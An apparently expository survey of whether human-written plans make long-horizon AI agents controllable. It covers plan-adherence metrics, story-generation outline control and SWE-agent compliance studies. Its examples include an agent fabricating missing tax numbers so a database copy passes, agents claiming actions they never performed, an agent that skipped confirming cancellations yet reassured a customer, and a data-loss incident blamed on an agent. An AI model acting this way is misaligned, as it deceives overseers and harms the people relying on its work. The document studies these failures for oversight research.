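# Whether human-authored high-level plans make long-horizon AI agents more controllable

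## What would it mean for a plan to control an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. People use agents to repair software, fill in web forms, answer customers and write long documents, and often give them a plan along with the task, such as an outline, a list of phases or a company's written procedure. The person who writes the plan usually hopes that it will improve the work and that the agent will do the work the way the writer decided. The second hope is about control, and most tests of agents address only the first. Control becomes harder to judge as tasks grow, because a five-line plan may have to cover hundreds of actions that its author never watches.

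### The loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model returns a final message. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), Codex eventually replaces the long conversation with a condensed version and continues from there.

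This basic loop has no step that compares an action with a plan. The model picks each action based on the text in its context, and a plan supplied at the start becomes a shrinking share of that text. Codex also gives the model a tool for writing and updating its own task plan, so a run can contain both a person's plan and the model's.

The action-by-action record of a run is its trajectory. The length of the task is its horizon, which researchers count either in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, since an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster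 than a person would. For GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, the 50% time horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure. A manager can use a time horizon to decide how large a job to give an agent, but it doesn't measure whether the agent will do the job in the prescribed way.

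### Plans, goals and rules

Suppose a company wants to move its billing records to a new database. "Move the billing records" is a goal: it names what to reach and leaves the route open. "Never send customer data outside the company's network" is a rule, which applies at every moment of the work whatever the route. A high-level plan is an ordered set of subgoals that leaves the detailed actions to the agent. For the billing records it might read:

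1. Count the records in the old database and list its tables.
2. Back up the old database to separate storage.
3. Copy the records into the new database.
4. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
5. Switch the billing software to the new database.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) represents a plan of this kind as P = [g₁, g₂, …, gₙ], where the agent must turn each subgoal gᵢ into a sequence of low-level actions. In its shopping example, the subgoals are to filter by price, sort the results and select the top item. The plan doesn't specify where to click, so the executor, meaning the model or the part of the system that turns plan steps into actions, has to decide that.

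The idea of controlling an agent with a plan is older than language models. In classical planning, a hierarchical task network breaks compound tasks into simpler ones until only directly executable actions remain. The programmer specifies in advance which breakdowns are allowed and what must be true before each action, whereas a language model given a line of English works these out itself.

Plans and rules can be hard to distinguish. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts checkable requirements from an agent's instructions and looks for violations in the trajectory. It treats "verify the customer's identity before changing the account" as a rule, even though the requirement concerns order, because it applies to every request that involves an account change. The tool represents the expected sequence of actions for a particular request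 separately, as a predicted plan. The distinction matters when interpreting results because an agent can break many style rules while carrying out every step of its plan, or follow the rules but skip steps.

### Four parts of controllability

An agent is controllable to the extent that a person can decide what it does by changing the plan, and can tell when it departs from that plan. Controllability has four parts, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

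**Adherence** is the degree to which a trajectory carries out the plan's steps, in order, without adding others. An agent deviates from the plan when it omits, adds, reorders, replaces or abandons a step, even if the result is good. Researchers score adherence with several formulas, which require only the plan and one trajectory.

**Responsiveness** is the degree to which an agent's behaviour changes to match a change in the plan. Measuring it takes at least two sets of runs. Let A(τ, P) be the adherence of trajectory τ to plan P, and let P′ be an altered plan. One natural measure is the average of A(τ, P′) over runs that received P′, minus its average over runs that received P. If the difference is zero, the edit did not change average adherence to P′. An agent that always backs up a database before working on it will score perfectly on step 2 of the billing plan, but it would have done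 so even if the plan had omitted that step.

An agent can match a plan without being controlled by it, because it might have taken the same steps anyway. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) studied SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers put a four-phase plan in its instructions: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. The study compared eight settings, including the standard plan, no plan, plans with a phase missing or added, and a plan with the phases reordered. Without a plan, most runs by one of the models, Devstral-small, still went through the same four phases. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Part of its good adherence to the standard plan therefore came from a habit learned in training that matched the plan.

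**Fidelity** is whether the agent did what the plan's author meant. A plan is short because its author relies on the reader to fill gaps sensibly, and meaning gets lost as the agent fills them. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) address related questions, using different model-based judges to score goal fulfilment, plan quality and plan adherence. They point out that an agent can strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem. But their judges compare actions with a stated plan, and the intention of the plan's author is often unstated. Measuring fidelity requires asking the author or writing down beforehand what each step is for.

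**Detectability** is the chance that a person or an automatic check notices a deviation when there is one, without raising so many false alarms that people stop looking. It depends on what the record contains and on whether the agent's account of the run is true. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) includes a check for whether the agent claimed actions it never executed. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He and Zhang, 2026) contrasts outcome supervision, where users verify only the final output, with process supervision, where they can inspect and edit the plan that several agents will carry out. In the paper's prototype, a model and a person shape that plan together. Under outcome supervision, users don't notice a deviation that leaves the output intact.

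### Three runs of one plan

Three invented runs of the billing plan show how these parts come apart.

The agent counts 80,000 records, backs them up, copies them to the new database, confirms that the counts match and switches the software to the new database. Between the check and the switch, 60 customers pay their bills, and those payments are recorded only in the old database. The company then sends reminders to people who have already paid. The agent followed the plan exactly, but the plan's author forgot to include pausing billing during the move.

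In the missing-backup case, the agent counts the records, skips step 2, copies, checks and switches. No payments arrive during the run, and every record is correct, so the run passes a test that examines the new database. But if the copying command had damaged the old database, there would have been no backup to restore it from. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that three months of customer data had vanished in nine seconds and blamed an AI agent (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*).

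*Invented tax numbers.* During step 3, the new database rejects 312 records because they lack a tax number. The agent makes up 312 plausible numbers, and the copy succeeds. The counts in step 4 match, and the switch in step 5 works. The agent has followed every step in order and added none to the plan, but no author who wrote "copy the records" would have meant for it to make up data.

| Run | All steps, in order | As the author meant | Result of a record count | Where the trouble shows |
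|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost payments | Yes | Yes | Passes at step 4 | In customers' complaints |
| Missing backup | No | No | Passes | In the trajectory, as a missing command |
| Invented tax numbers | Yes | No | Passes | Inside the copying script |

An automatic search for a backup command would quickly catch the missing backup, but a reviewer could catch the invented tax numbers only by reading what the agent did within a step that looks complete. None of the runs tests responsiveness. The company would have to change the plan, for example by adding an instruction to pause billing before step 3, and see whether the agent follows it.

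### Why task success is a poor substitute

Nearly all the standard tests of agents score the final state, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests or a database holds the right entries. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that fails gets the same score whether it departed from a good plan or faithfully executed a bad one. An agent can also succeed by a wasteful route, from memory of the answer, or by chance.

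Sharma and colleagues describe a real trajectory much like the missing backup. An airline customer had seven reservations and suspected that some were duplicates. The agent, running on the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the conflicts, cancelled the right two bookings and told the customer that all was well, but never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. It scored 1.0 on the benchmark, the maximum, because the database ended in the correct state. AgentPex, which flagged the omitted check and several breaches of style and protocol, gave it 85 out of 100. The agent never received the expected steps, which AgentPex derived from the task description, so the case shows a gap in the scoring and should not count as disobedience to a supplied plan.

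Cao and colleagues examined airline and retail conversations by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a procedural violation, as judged by GPT-5. Most violations involved breaking company policy or giving the customer inaccurate information. The range therefore shows how often a success score can miss procedural violations, but it doesn't estimate how often agents depart from their plans.

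Successful runs do not always follow the plan more closely than failed ones. Liu and colleagues found that they did for some models, but with GPT-5 mini the failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to the model skipping bug reproduction when the problem was easy and keeping to the plan when it was hard.

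### Who wrote the plan, and how it binds

Who wrote a plan is a separate question from whether the agent has to follow it, though the two are easily confused. A person may have written the plan, a model may have written it, or a model may have drafted it for a person to edit or approve. An advisory plan sits in the model's instructions, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Liu and colleagues call the human-written plan in SWE-agent "advisory". An enforced plan is part of the software around the model, and that software restricts what the model can do next. In the billing case, the software might withhold the copying tool until a backup file exists. That would have prevented the missing backup but not the invented tax numbers.

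Who wrote a plan does not determine whether it binds the agent. Oota and colleagues had models write plans, then compared giving such a plan to an ordinary agent as text with running the task through software built around the type of plan the model had chosen. Authorship can also be mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents as everyday assistants, a model drafted a step-by-step plan that users could revise before execution. Aghzal and colleagues compare models' plans with what they call human-authored ones, but a model helped write those too. Experts marked the essential points of each web task, the model gpt-5-nano turned the marks into sentences, and the researchers corrected the sentences by hand.

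Much of the research on plan-following uses plans written by models, because these are easy to produce in large numbers. The results are relevant to human plans in one respect, since the executor receives text either way, and if it loses track of a list after forty actions, it will probably do so whoever wrote the list. Oota and colleagues found that agents with an advisory plan completed its steps in the declared order in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models had written those plans themselves, so unfamiliar human phrasing cannot explain the failures.

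Percentages measured with model-written plans could be too high or too low for human-written ones. A model's plan probably resembles what the model would have done anyway, which would inflate its adherence and leave its responsiveness untested. A person may ask for a step that the model would never have chosen, such as a backup that an auditor requires, and control matters most in those cases. On the other hand, models write longer plans. For the same web tasks, Aghzal and colleagues counted an average of 5.5 subgoals in the models' plain-English plans and 3.0 in the human reference plans. In every pairing of model and benchmark that Oota and colleagues tried, agents kept the shortest plans intact most often, so a short human plan might be kept intact more often too, though it would leave more to the executor's interpretation. Experiments with purely model-written plans can't measure fidelity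 to the individual steps. They can show whether the agent served the user's goal, but no person wrote the steps, so the agent could not have misread what a person meant by them.

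## Do story generators keep to an outline?

Stories are a good test of plan-following because an outline lists events and a reader can check whether they happen. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) traces the practice of planning a story before writing it to neural story generators of 2018 and the 2019 system Plan-and-Write. Those early systems produced between five sentences and a couple of paragraphs. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. OpenAI's GPT-3 expanded a short premise into a setting, a few characters and a three-point outline, then wrote four passages for each point in turn. Human raters judged 64% of these stories relevant to the premise, against 44% of those GPT-3 wrote without a plan. But relevance to a premise is a loose standard, and *DOC* (Yang, Klein and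 colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that many of the *Re3* stories left out parts of their outlines.

Re3's software put each outline point in the prompt for four passages in a row and then moved on, so the model could not skip ahead or reorder the points. But the model decided what happened within each passage. The outline was therefore enforced for the order of the points but only advisory for their content, which is where the omissions occurred. Re3 also ranked several drafts of each passage by their relevance to the current point, but ranking helps only if at least one draft contains the planned event.

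### A longer outline and a push on every word

DOC, short for Detailed Outline Control, builds on Re3. It replaces the three-point outline with a much more detailed one and adds a component that influences the model's choice of each word.

The outline is a tree. GPT-3 writes the top-level points and then expands them breadth-first, writing the sub-events of every top-level point before breaking any sub-event down further. In one example, the first point is that Jenna Adams meets Brian Johnson and feels drawn to him. Its two sub-events are that she feels an instant connection and that the two start dating. For each new item, GPT-3 proposes several candidates. Filters remove those that repeat events from elsewhere in the tree, and small scoring models choose among the rest based on how well they fit the parent item or the order of events. Every item also gets a setting and a list of characters.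 In the tests, the trees had three levels, with two to five branches at each split, and the finished stories averaged about 3,500 words.

DOC then drafts the story one leaf at a time, a leaf being an outline item with nothing below it. The prompt contains the leaf's event, the next item in the outline, the relevant characters, summaries of the earlier story and the passage just before. The model's context window held only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so it always excluded most of a finished story. DOC stays on a leaf until the text scores high enough on relevance to that leaf and on coherence, whereas Re3 wrote the same amount for every point.

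While the model drafts, a second and much smaller model acts as the controller. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and higher scores become higher probabilities. The controller estimates whether the passage so far matches the current outline item, and DOC adds its estimate to the writer's own score. For a candidate token w:

score(w) = g(w) + λ · c(w)

Here g(w) is the score from the writing model, c(w) is the controller's addition and λ is the control strength. At λ = 0 the controller has no effect. DOC sets λ to 0 at the start of each leaf and raises it with every further drafting step, so the controller's influence grows the longer a passage takes to reach its event.

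The controller's ability to detect drift depends on its training examples. When every example was either entirely on topic or entirely off topic, the controller learned to accept any passage that began well, and longer passages soon strayed. Yang and colleagues therefore joined passages from the same story, so that the text began with the right event and then switched to a different part, and trained the controller to reject everything after the switch.

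This kind of control needs efficient access to the writing model's scores at every token, so a user who receives only finished text cannot raise λ. Because the GPT-3 interface did not offer that access, the team drafted its stories with Meta's OPT-175B.

### How much of the outline reached the page

The story generators DOC and Re3 wrote from the same model-produced settings, characters and top-level outlines. Annotators compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words that covered the same top-level point, and could mark either, both or neither as faithful to it. They marked 65.3% of DOC's passages as faithful and 37.1% of Re3's. DOC also scored higher on plot coherence, at 67.6% to 45.1%. When DOC was compared with a plain OPT-175B that was given only the premise, the current point and the recent text, its faithfulness score rose to 78.9%. These faithfulness scores depend on which system DOC is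 compared with, so they don't measure the share of the outline that a system follows.

A second test comes closer to measuring adherence. For each leaf, one annotator looked for the event in the corresponding passage and the passages just before and after it. The event appeared for 58.5% of the leaves with the controller on and 37.8% with it off. The controller made a large difference, but about four in ten planned events still did not happen where the outline put them. Yang and colleagues suggest that some leaves were vague or made little sense in context, and that the controller may have been too weak. The test counts only missing events, so adding unplanned ones would not lower a story's score.

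DOC rarely strayed far from the top-level outline but often missed its lower-level details. A reviewer who checks only the broad plot would therefore overrate it.

### What people felt they controlled

Yang and colleagues also ran DOC and Re3 with people in the loop, 20 times. In each run, a model turned a person's premise into a plan with a one-level outline, and the person edited it for up to five minutes. Both systems started from this edited plan. For DOC, the model added a second and then a third level to the outline, and the person could edit for up to five minutes after each addition. For Re3, the person could keep editing the one-level plan for up to ten more minutes. Each system's plan thus got up to 15 minutes of editing. Each system then wrote a story, and the person compared the two.

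| Question to the participant | DOC | Re3 | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose passage better followed your intent as author? | 80.0% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Whose workflow gave you more control? | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Which was more helpful or intuitive? | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Which would you use again if you cared about quality? | 75% | 15% | 10% |

On control, DOC won 16 runs, Re3 won one and three were undecided. The result is lopsided enough to take seriously despite the small number of runs. However, the experiment compares a three-level outline plus a controller with a one-level outline and no controller. People edited a model's plan in both arms and no one worked without a plan, so the experiment can't show how much control having a plan gives.

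The experiment with people also cannot separate the effects of DOC's detailed outline and its controller. A test on ten fully automatic stories suggests that both matter for keeping to the top-level outline. Relevance was 73.5% for DOC against 52.0% without the controller, and in another comparison 64.7% against 41.2% without the detailed outline. People may also have felt more in control simply because DOC gave them more to edit.

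The question about intent is still useful because it measures fidelity, which few studies of plan-following do. No one generated a second story from an altered plan, so responsiveness was not measured.

### The price of a tighter grip

When Yang and colleagues raised λ further, the prose became narrower and more repetitive, so a larger λ is not a simple remedy for missing events. This is probably because the controller rewards text that resembles a short summary of the event, and the surest way to resemble a summary is to restate it. Increasing λ gradually is a compromise that gives the model freedom at the start of each leaf, when it still has time to reach the event without help.

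Even at the strengths DOC used, the controller may have made the stories less interesting. In the ten-story comparison, annotators called 50.0% of the passages interesting with the controller on and 58.8% with it off, though the difference was not statistically significant. The detailed outline seems to have made the stories more interesting. Annotators preferred DOC's passages to Re3's on interest by 60.1% to 39.4%, which the team attributes to the richer supply of events. On this evidence, someone who wants the model to carry out more of a plan is less likely to dull the story by adding detail to the outline than by strengthening the controller, though the added detail also creates more items for the model to miss.

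### Contradicting the story and leaving the outline

By 2026 models could write far longer stories than DOC's, but most of the newer benchmarks measure something other than how closely a story follows its outline. Checking a story for contradictions, meaning pairs of passages that cannot both be true, does not show whether it followed its outline.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model contradicting the story in one game and breaking the script in another. In the first game, based on *Alien*, the record listed Captain Dallas as on the bridge, but the model then put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there. In the second, based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the model had Indiana Jones complain about snakes in the opening temple, although the plot didn't call for his phobia to appear until a later scene. The complaint broke the script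 without conflicting with anything already in the story.

The simplest way for a story generator to depart from its outline is to stop early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for texts of 100 sections. GPT-4o mini stopped after seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after two. Newer models do much better, though unevenly. When *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) requested 10,000 words in a single call, 74% of first attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna came within a fifth of the target, compared with 21% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

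The main benchmark for contradictions is ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*. It has 2,000 prompts, most for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the prompts from existing stories, and the same model searches the generated stories for conflicting passages. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 0.113, or about one error in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, and the weakest model scored more than 3.

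Errors rose roughly linearly with story length, so longer stories had more errors in total but about the same number per page. The correlation between length and errors was strong for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.973) and weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478).

Most models tested on ConStory-Bench contradicted themselves more often when the prompt gave only a minimal set-up than when it gave a fairly complete plot to expand. An outline may therefore help a story stay consistent, although the two groups of prompts came from different stories. The benchmark does not measure whether the expanded stories contained the events in their outlines.

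Error counts start to become unreliable beyond 10,000 words. Wan and Chen found that a model judging a whole novel-length text reports too few contradictions. For an early version of their own system, the measured error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, with no sign that the writing had improved. They now have the judging model look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking each against everything before it.

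### A good outline and a good text

If models followed their outlines closely, better outlines should produce better stories. Song tested this with seven ways of generating long texts and found only moderate rank correlations (0.43 to 0.58) between scores for the outlines and scores for the finished writing. The method that made a single call with no planning stage had the highest average on one of the two overall measures of writing quality, though its lead was tiny.

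The evidence is weak because the writing scores rest on six samples, the same model wrote and judged them, and the systems extracted their outlines from existing texts instead of inventing them. Song also points out that nobody controlled how faithfully the writing stage expanded each outline. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a moderate correlation means that outline quality has only a limited effect or that the model didn't follow the outlines.

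In a much larger experiment, *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 12 models continued interactive stories for up to 20 steps under 12 software setups, for a total of 6,048 runs. In half of the setups, a model planned at most 12 plot beats before each step was narrated. Among the six leading models, which included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning raised the score for meaningful development by 3.4 points out of 100 but lowered consistency by 5.3. It also made more runs stop early. The older and mostly smaller Qwen models scored 5.9 points lower on development with the same kind of plan.

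Models wrote these plans, each plan covered only the next scene, and no one scored whether the stories followed them. The result still counts against the idea that adding a plan makes a long text more orderly. A plan introduces new events, and each one has to stay consistent with the rest of the text.

### Holding a script against a player

The benchmark by Ma and colleagues is one of the few that count breaches of a script separately from contradictions. They started from synopses of 100 films, so the plots are human-authored. Models converted each synopsis into a list of starting facts, an ordered series of plot steps and a set of commitments, and experts reviewed every conversion and corrected or regenerated the faulty ones. The commitments are conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a given order, and goals that the story must reach.

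One model narrates the story and has all the plot steps in its prompt. A second plays the main character and tries to break the story, for example by having Tony Stark fly off in his armour before he has built it. A third checks every reply. The game ends at the first confirmed conflict, when the narrator has met all the goals, or after 100 turns.

GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the six narrators, with 42% of its games still running after 20 turns. It broke a commitment in 24% of games and contradicted an established fact in 40%. The figures for Kimi-K2.5 were 54% and 66%. A game stops at the first conflict, so any later ones are not counted, and these rates probably understate how often conflicts would occur in a long session.

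The narrators made little progress through the plot. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average and got through 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and got through 15%. A typical plot had about 15 steps and the limit was 100 turns, so the narrators had ample time. A narrator can avoid breaking an ordering rule by stalling, so it would score well if only violations were counted.

The hostile player accounts for some of the failures. GPT-4o mini breached commitments in 26% of games with the hostile player and 9% with a cooperative one. Even with the cooperative player, it covered only about a fifth of the plot and never reached all the goals in a game. A human narrator who faced the hostile player in the *Iron Man* game completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns and met every goal, whereas GPT-5.2 completed one step in 73 turns. The human result comes from one person and one film, so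 it shows that the task is possible but can't establish a human average.

Adding memory to the narrator led to a trade-off much like the one in DOC. Ma and colleagues added HiAgent, a system that condenses earlier events into summaries, to GPT-4o mini. Breaches of commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but replies that ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%.

### Keeping a record of the story

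An outline written in advance can't include details the model invents while writing. If the model gives a character a limp in chapter 3, the outline for chapter 9 won't mention it. Several recent systems therefore keep a running record of the story's state alongside the outline.

Wan and Chen's NSTAgent first has a model write a chapter-by-chapter outline, which then stays fixed. Before each chapter, the model receives the outline and a record of each character's current state, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and unresolved promises to the reader, such as a planted clue. It can also search or reread earlier chapters. After each chapter, the model updates the record, where a promise stays until the model marks it as resolved. Even at 100,000 words, the record held only about a dozen characters and fewer than ten unresolved promises.

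The comparison system used the same outlines but replaced NSTAgent's record with a free-text summary, rewritten after every chapter. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent made 6.4 errors per 10,000 words in 10,000-word stories and 7.2 in 100,000-word stories, while the summary version made 9.2 and 11.8. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems were level in the shorter stories, but in the longer ones NSTAgent made 7.2 errors per 10,000 words and the summary version made 9.4. These figures aren't directly comparable with ConStory-Bench's because the judge and the counting method were different. Since both systems used the same outlines, the gain came from memory rather than better planning.

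A record seems to help when it replaces text that the model can't see. A similar record brought no stable gain in consistency in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the model had the complete history in its prompt.

NSTAgent's software accepts a chapter only if its length is close to the planned word count, but it doesn't check whether the planned events occur. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does check the content of each scene. A model first lists what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what it must not change. The system then checks the draft against that list, repairs individual sentences, and rejects the scene if violations remain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a target of 3,000 words, errors fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. The test used only 20 stories at each length. GPT-5.4-nano also made no errors at 3,000 words with or without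 the system, so the test could show little benefit for some models.

The list of required changes comes closest in this group to an automatic test of adherence to the outline. However, a model writes the list, and the published scores cover only contradictions. If a person wrote the list instead, the share of scenes that passed would be some evidence of human control.

In *Planning Beyond Text*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the outline itself. They argue that early mistakes in a plain-text plan carry through to everything after them, and that such a plan is hard to revise without rewriting it. In their system, PLOTTER, models plan the plot as a graph of causally linked events, and ordinary code rejects any edit that creates a causal loop or leaves an event off the path from beginning to end. These checks improve the plan before the writing starts, but the writer may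 still not follow it. Other systems revise the outline during writing, which amounts to replanning.

### From stories to agents that act

Some of this should hold for any model working from a written plan. Software that makes a model take the steps in order does not guarantee what happens within a step, as Re3's missing plot points show. Models follow a plan's broad phases better than its details, so an agent's run can look faithful in outline even when the details are wrong. A plan fixed at the start also lacks facts that the run produces, such as a character's limp or the name of a file the agent has just created. Even when the plan is right, models become less accurate over many steps, and longer stories likewise give them more chances to go wrong.

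The biggest difference is that a story has no environment that can make the plan fail. If the outline has the heroine discover a cure, the model can make it true by writing the sentence, but an agent cannot back up a database by writing that it has done so. If the disk is full or the password is out of date, the agent cannot carry out the next step as written. The player in the film games comes closest to such an environment, because the player keeps changing the situation, but the narrator still decides what each attempt leads to.

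Omissions are easier to interpret in stories than in agents' work. Nothing outside the text prevented the missing events in DOC's stories, so most of these omissions reflect either a poor outline item or a failure to follow it. An agent that skips a step may have forgotten it, judged it unnecessary, or found it impossible.

Stories are also easier to inspect than agent runs. The text is both the product and the full record of what the model did, so anyone who reads it can find the missing event. Finding a step that an agent skipped, as in the missing-backup case, requires reading the trajectory, and judging whether the omission matters requires working out what the agent knew when it left the plan.

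## Do coding agents follow the plan they are given?

*From Plan to Action*, by Liu and colleagues, covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. Reading them all by hand would take too long, so the researchers used software to assign each action to a phase of the plan. Bug fixing suits this approach because the actions come in recognisable kinds, such as opening a file, running a test or editing the program. The plans are human-authored, unlike those in the work of Oota and colleagues, where models declared their own. SWE-agent's developers wrote its standard plan, and the researchers wrote the variations.

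### Eight versions of one plan

In each run, the agent had to resolve a GitHub issue (a bug report or change request for a software project) by editing the project's code. Of the issues, 497 came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. SWE-agent ran on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral.

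The four phases of the standard plan are:

- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant code.
- Reproduction (R): write and run new tests that fail because of the bug.
- Patching (P): edit the program to fix the bug.
- Validation (V): run the reproduction tests again and write new ones to check the fix.

Other coding agents, including OpenHands and Trae Agent, have similar plans in their instructions. The variations each change one thing.

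| Setting | Plan in the agent's instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | N, R, P, V |
| No plan | None, only a general instruction to resolve the issue |
| No reproduction | N, P, V |
| No validation | N, R, P |
| Existing tests added | Run the project's existing tests, then N, R, P, V, then run them again |
| Summary added | N, R, P, V, then summarise the changes |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V |
| Reminder | N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps |

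Counting three rounds of the standard plan and one of every other setting, 528 issues and four models make 21,120 runs.

### Scoring a run against its plan

The software labels each action by its type and timing. Inspecting files counts as navigation. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction if the agent hasn't yet edited the program, and as validation if it has. Running the project's existing tests falls outside the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the software's almost perfectly.

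Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases, and S the set of phases that appear in the run. Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that the agent visited at least once:

PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

To measure order compliance, the software records the step at which each phase first occurs and lists these step numbers in plan order, as i₁, …, iₘ. It then finds the longest increasing subsequence (LIS), the largest set of numbers in the list, not necessarily adjacent, that increases from left to right.

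POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Phase fidelity falls when the run contains kinds of action that are not in the plan:

PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

Despite its name, phase fidelity doesn't measure whether the agent did what the plan's author meant. Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one of the study's examples, the agent wrote and ran tests in steps 1 to 4, then read the code in steps 5 to 7. It first edited the program at step 8 and first validated the edit at step 10. It visited all four of the plan's phases and did nothing outside them, so phase compliance and phase fidelity are both 1. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three of these four numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. Overall compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

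In another example, the agent read the code for three steps, edited the program at step 4 and submitted the result. It skipped reproduction and validation, so its phase compliance is 2/4. Its order compliance is also 2/4, because the skipped phases have no first occurrence to count. Its phase fidelity is 1, and its overall compliance is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63. Neither run resolved its issue.

These scores can overstate how well an agent followed its plan. The agent that scored 0.63 carried out only half its plan, and the one that scored 0.91 did its reading after its testing, which defeats much of the purpose of reading first.

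A more serious weakness is that a single visit to a phase, however cursory, counts as completing it. An agent that writes a test which checks nothing, runs it once and moves on gets full credit for reproduction. Phase fidelity is just as coarse, because it counts the kinds of extra action an agent takes but not how often it takes them. Running the existing tests once lowers it from 1 to 4/5, and running them fifty times lowers it no further. The scores therefore detect skipped phases well but don't reliably measure how well the agent carried out the phases it visited.

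### What the models did without a plan

No model followed the standard plan perfectly. Devstral-small went through the four phases in order but added other kinds of action. GPT-5 mini also added actions and usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with a phase fidelity of 0.99, but often left phases out or did them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance overall.

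The runs without a plan help explain these differences. Devstral-small mostly kept to all four phases even without one. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often skipping reproduction. Both DeepSeek models tended to read some code and patch it, leaving out reproduction or validation. Liu and colleagues conclude that each model has an internalised workflow, a way of fixing bugs that it learned in training and uses when it isn't given a plan.

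These habits may come from the standard plan itself. Developers have built similar plans into several coding agents, and a model may have trained on records of those agents at work. The models may also have seen solutions to the SWE-bench Verified issues, in which case an agent could go straight to the right patch without reproducing the issue first.

### Which edits changed behaviour

The altered plans test responsiveness, on which the models differed a great deal.

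| Model | No plan | Reproduction removed | Existing tests added at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Mostly all four phases | Still reproduced bugs, but less consistently than with no plan | Ran them, but after navigation instead of before it |
| GPT-5 mini | Part of the plan, often without reproduction | Still reproduced bugs, but less consistently than with no plan | Ran them first and again after validation, as the plan required |
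| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly navigation and patching | Almost never reproduced bugs | Left out many phases |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly navigation and patching | Malformed tool calls in 349 runs | Persistent tool-call errors |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, the two models that habitually reproduced bugs, did so less consistently with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan. Models seem to treat a list of phases as roughly complete, so omitting one discourages it even though the plan doesn't forbid it. Both models still reproduced bugs, though. With three phases in the plan, one extra kind of action lowers phase fidelity to 0.75 and two lower it to 0.6. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.75, and Devstral-small about 0.55.

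Neither DeepSeek model reproduced bugs often under the shortened plan, but they rarely did so without a plan either, so this is weak evidence that they were following it.

The order scores for the reordered plan indicate that Devstral-small largely kept to its habit of reproducing bugs before patching. An agent that ignored the change and worked in the standard order would score 0.75 for order against the reordered plan, because three of the four first occurrences would still be in increasing order. With the reordered plan in its instructions, Devstral-small averaged 0.75 in the runs that resolved their issue and 0.71 in the others. It also kept closely to the standard order when it had the standard plan, so the edit had almost no effect on the order of its work.

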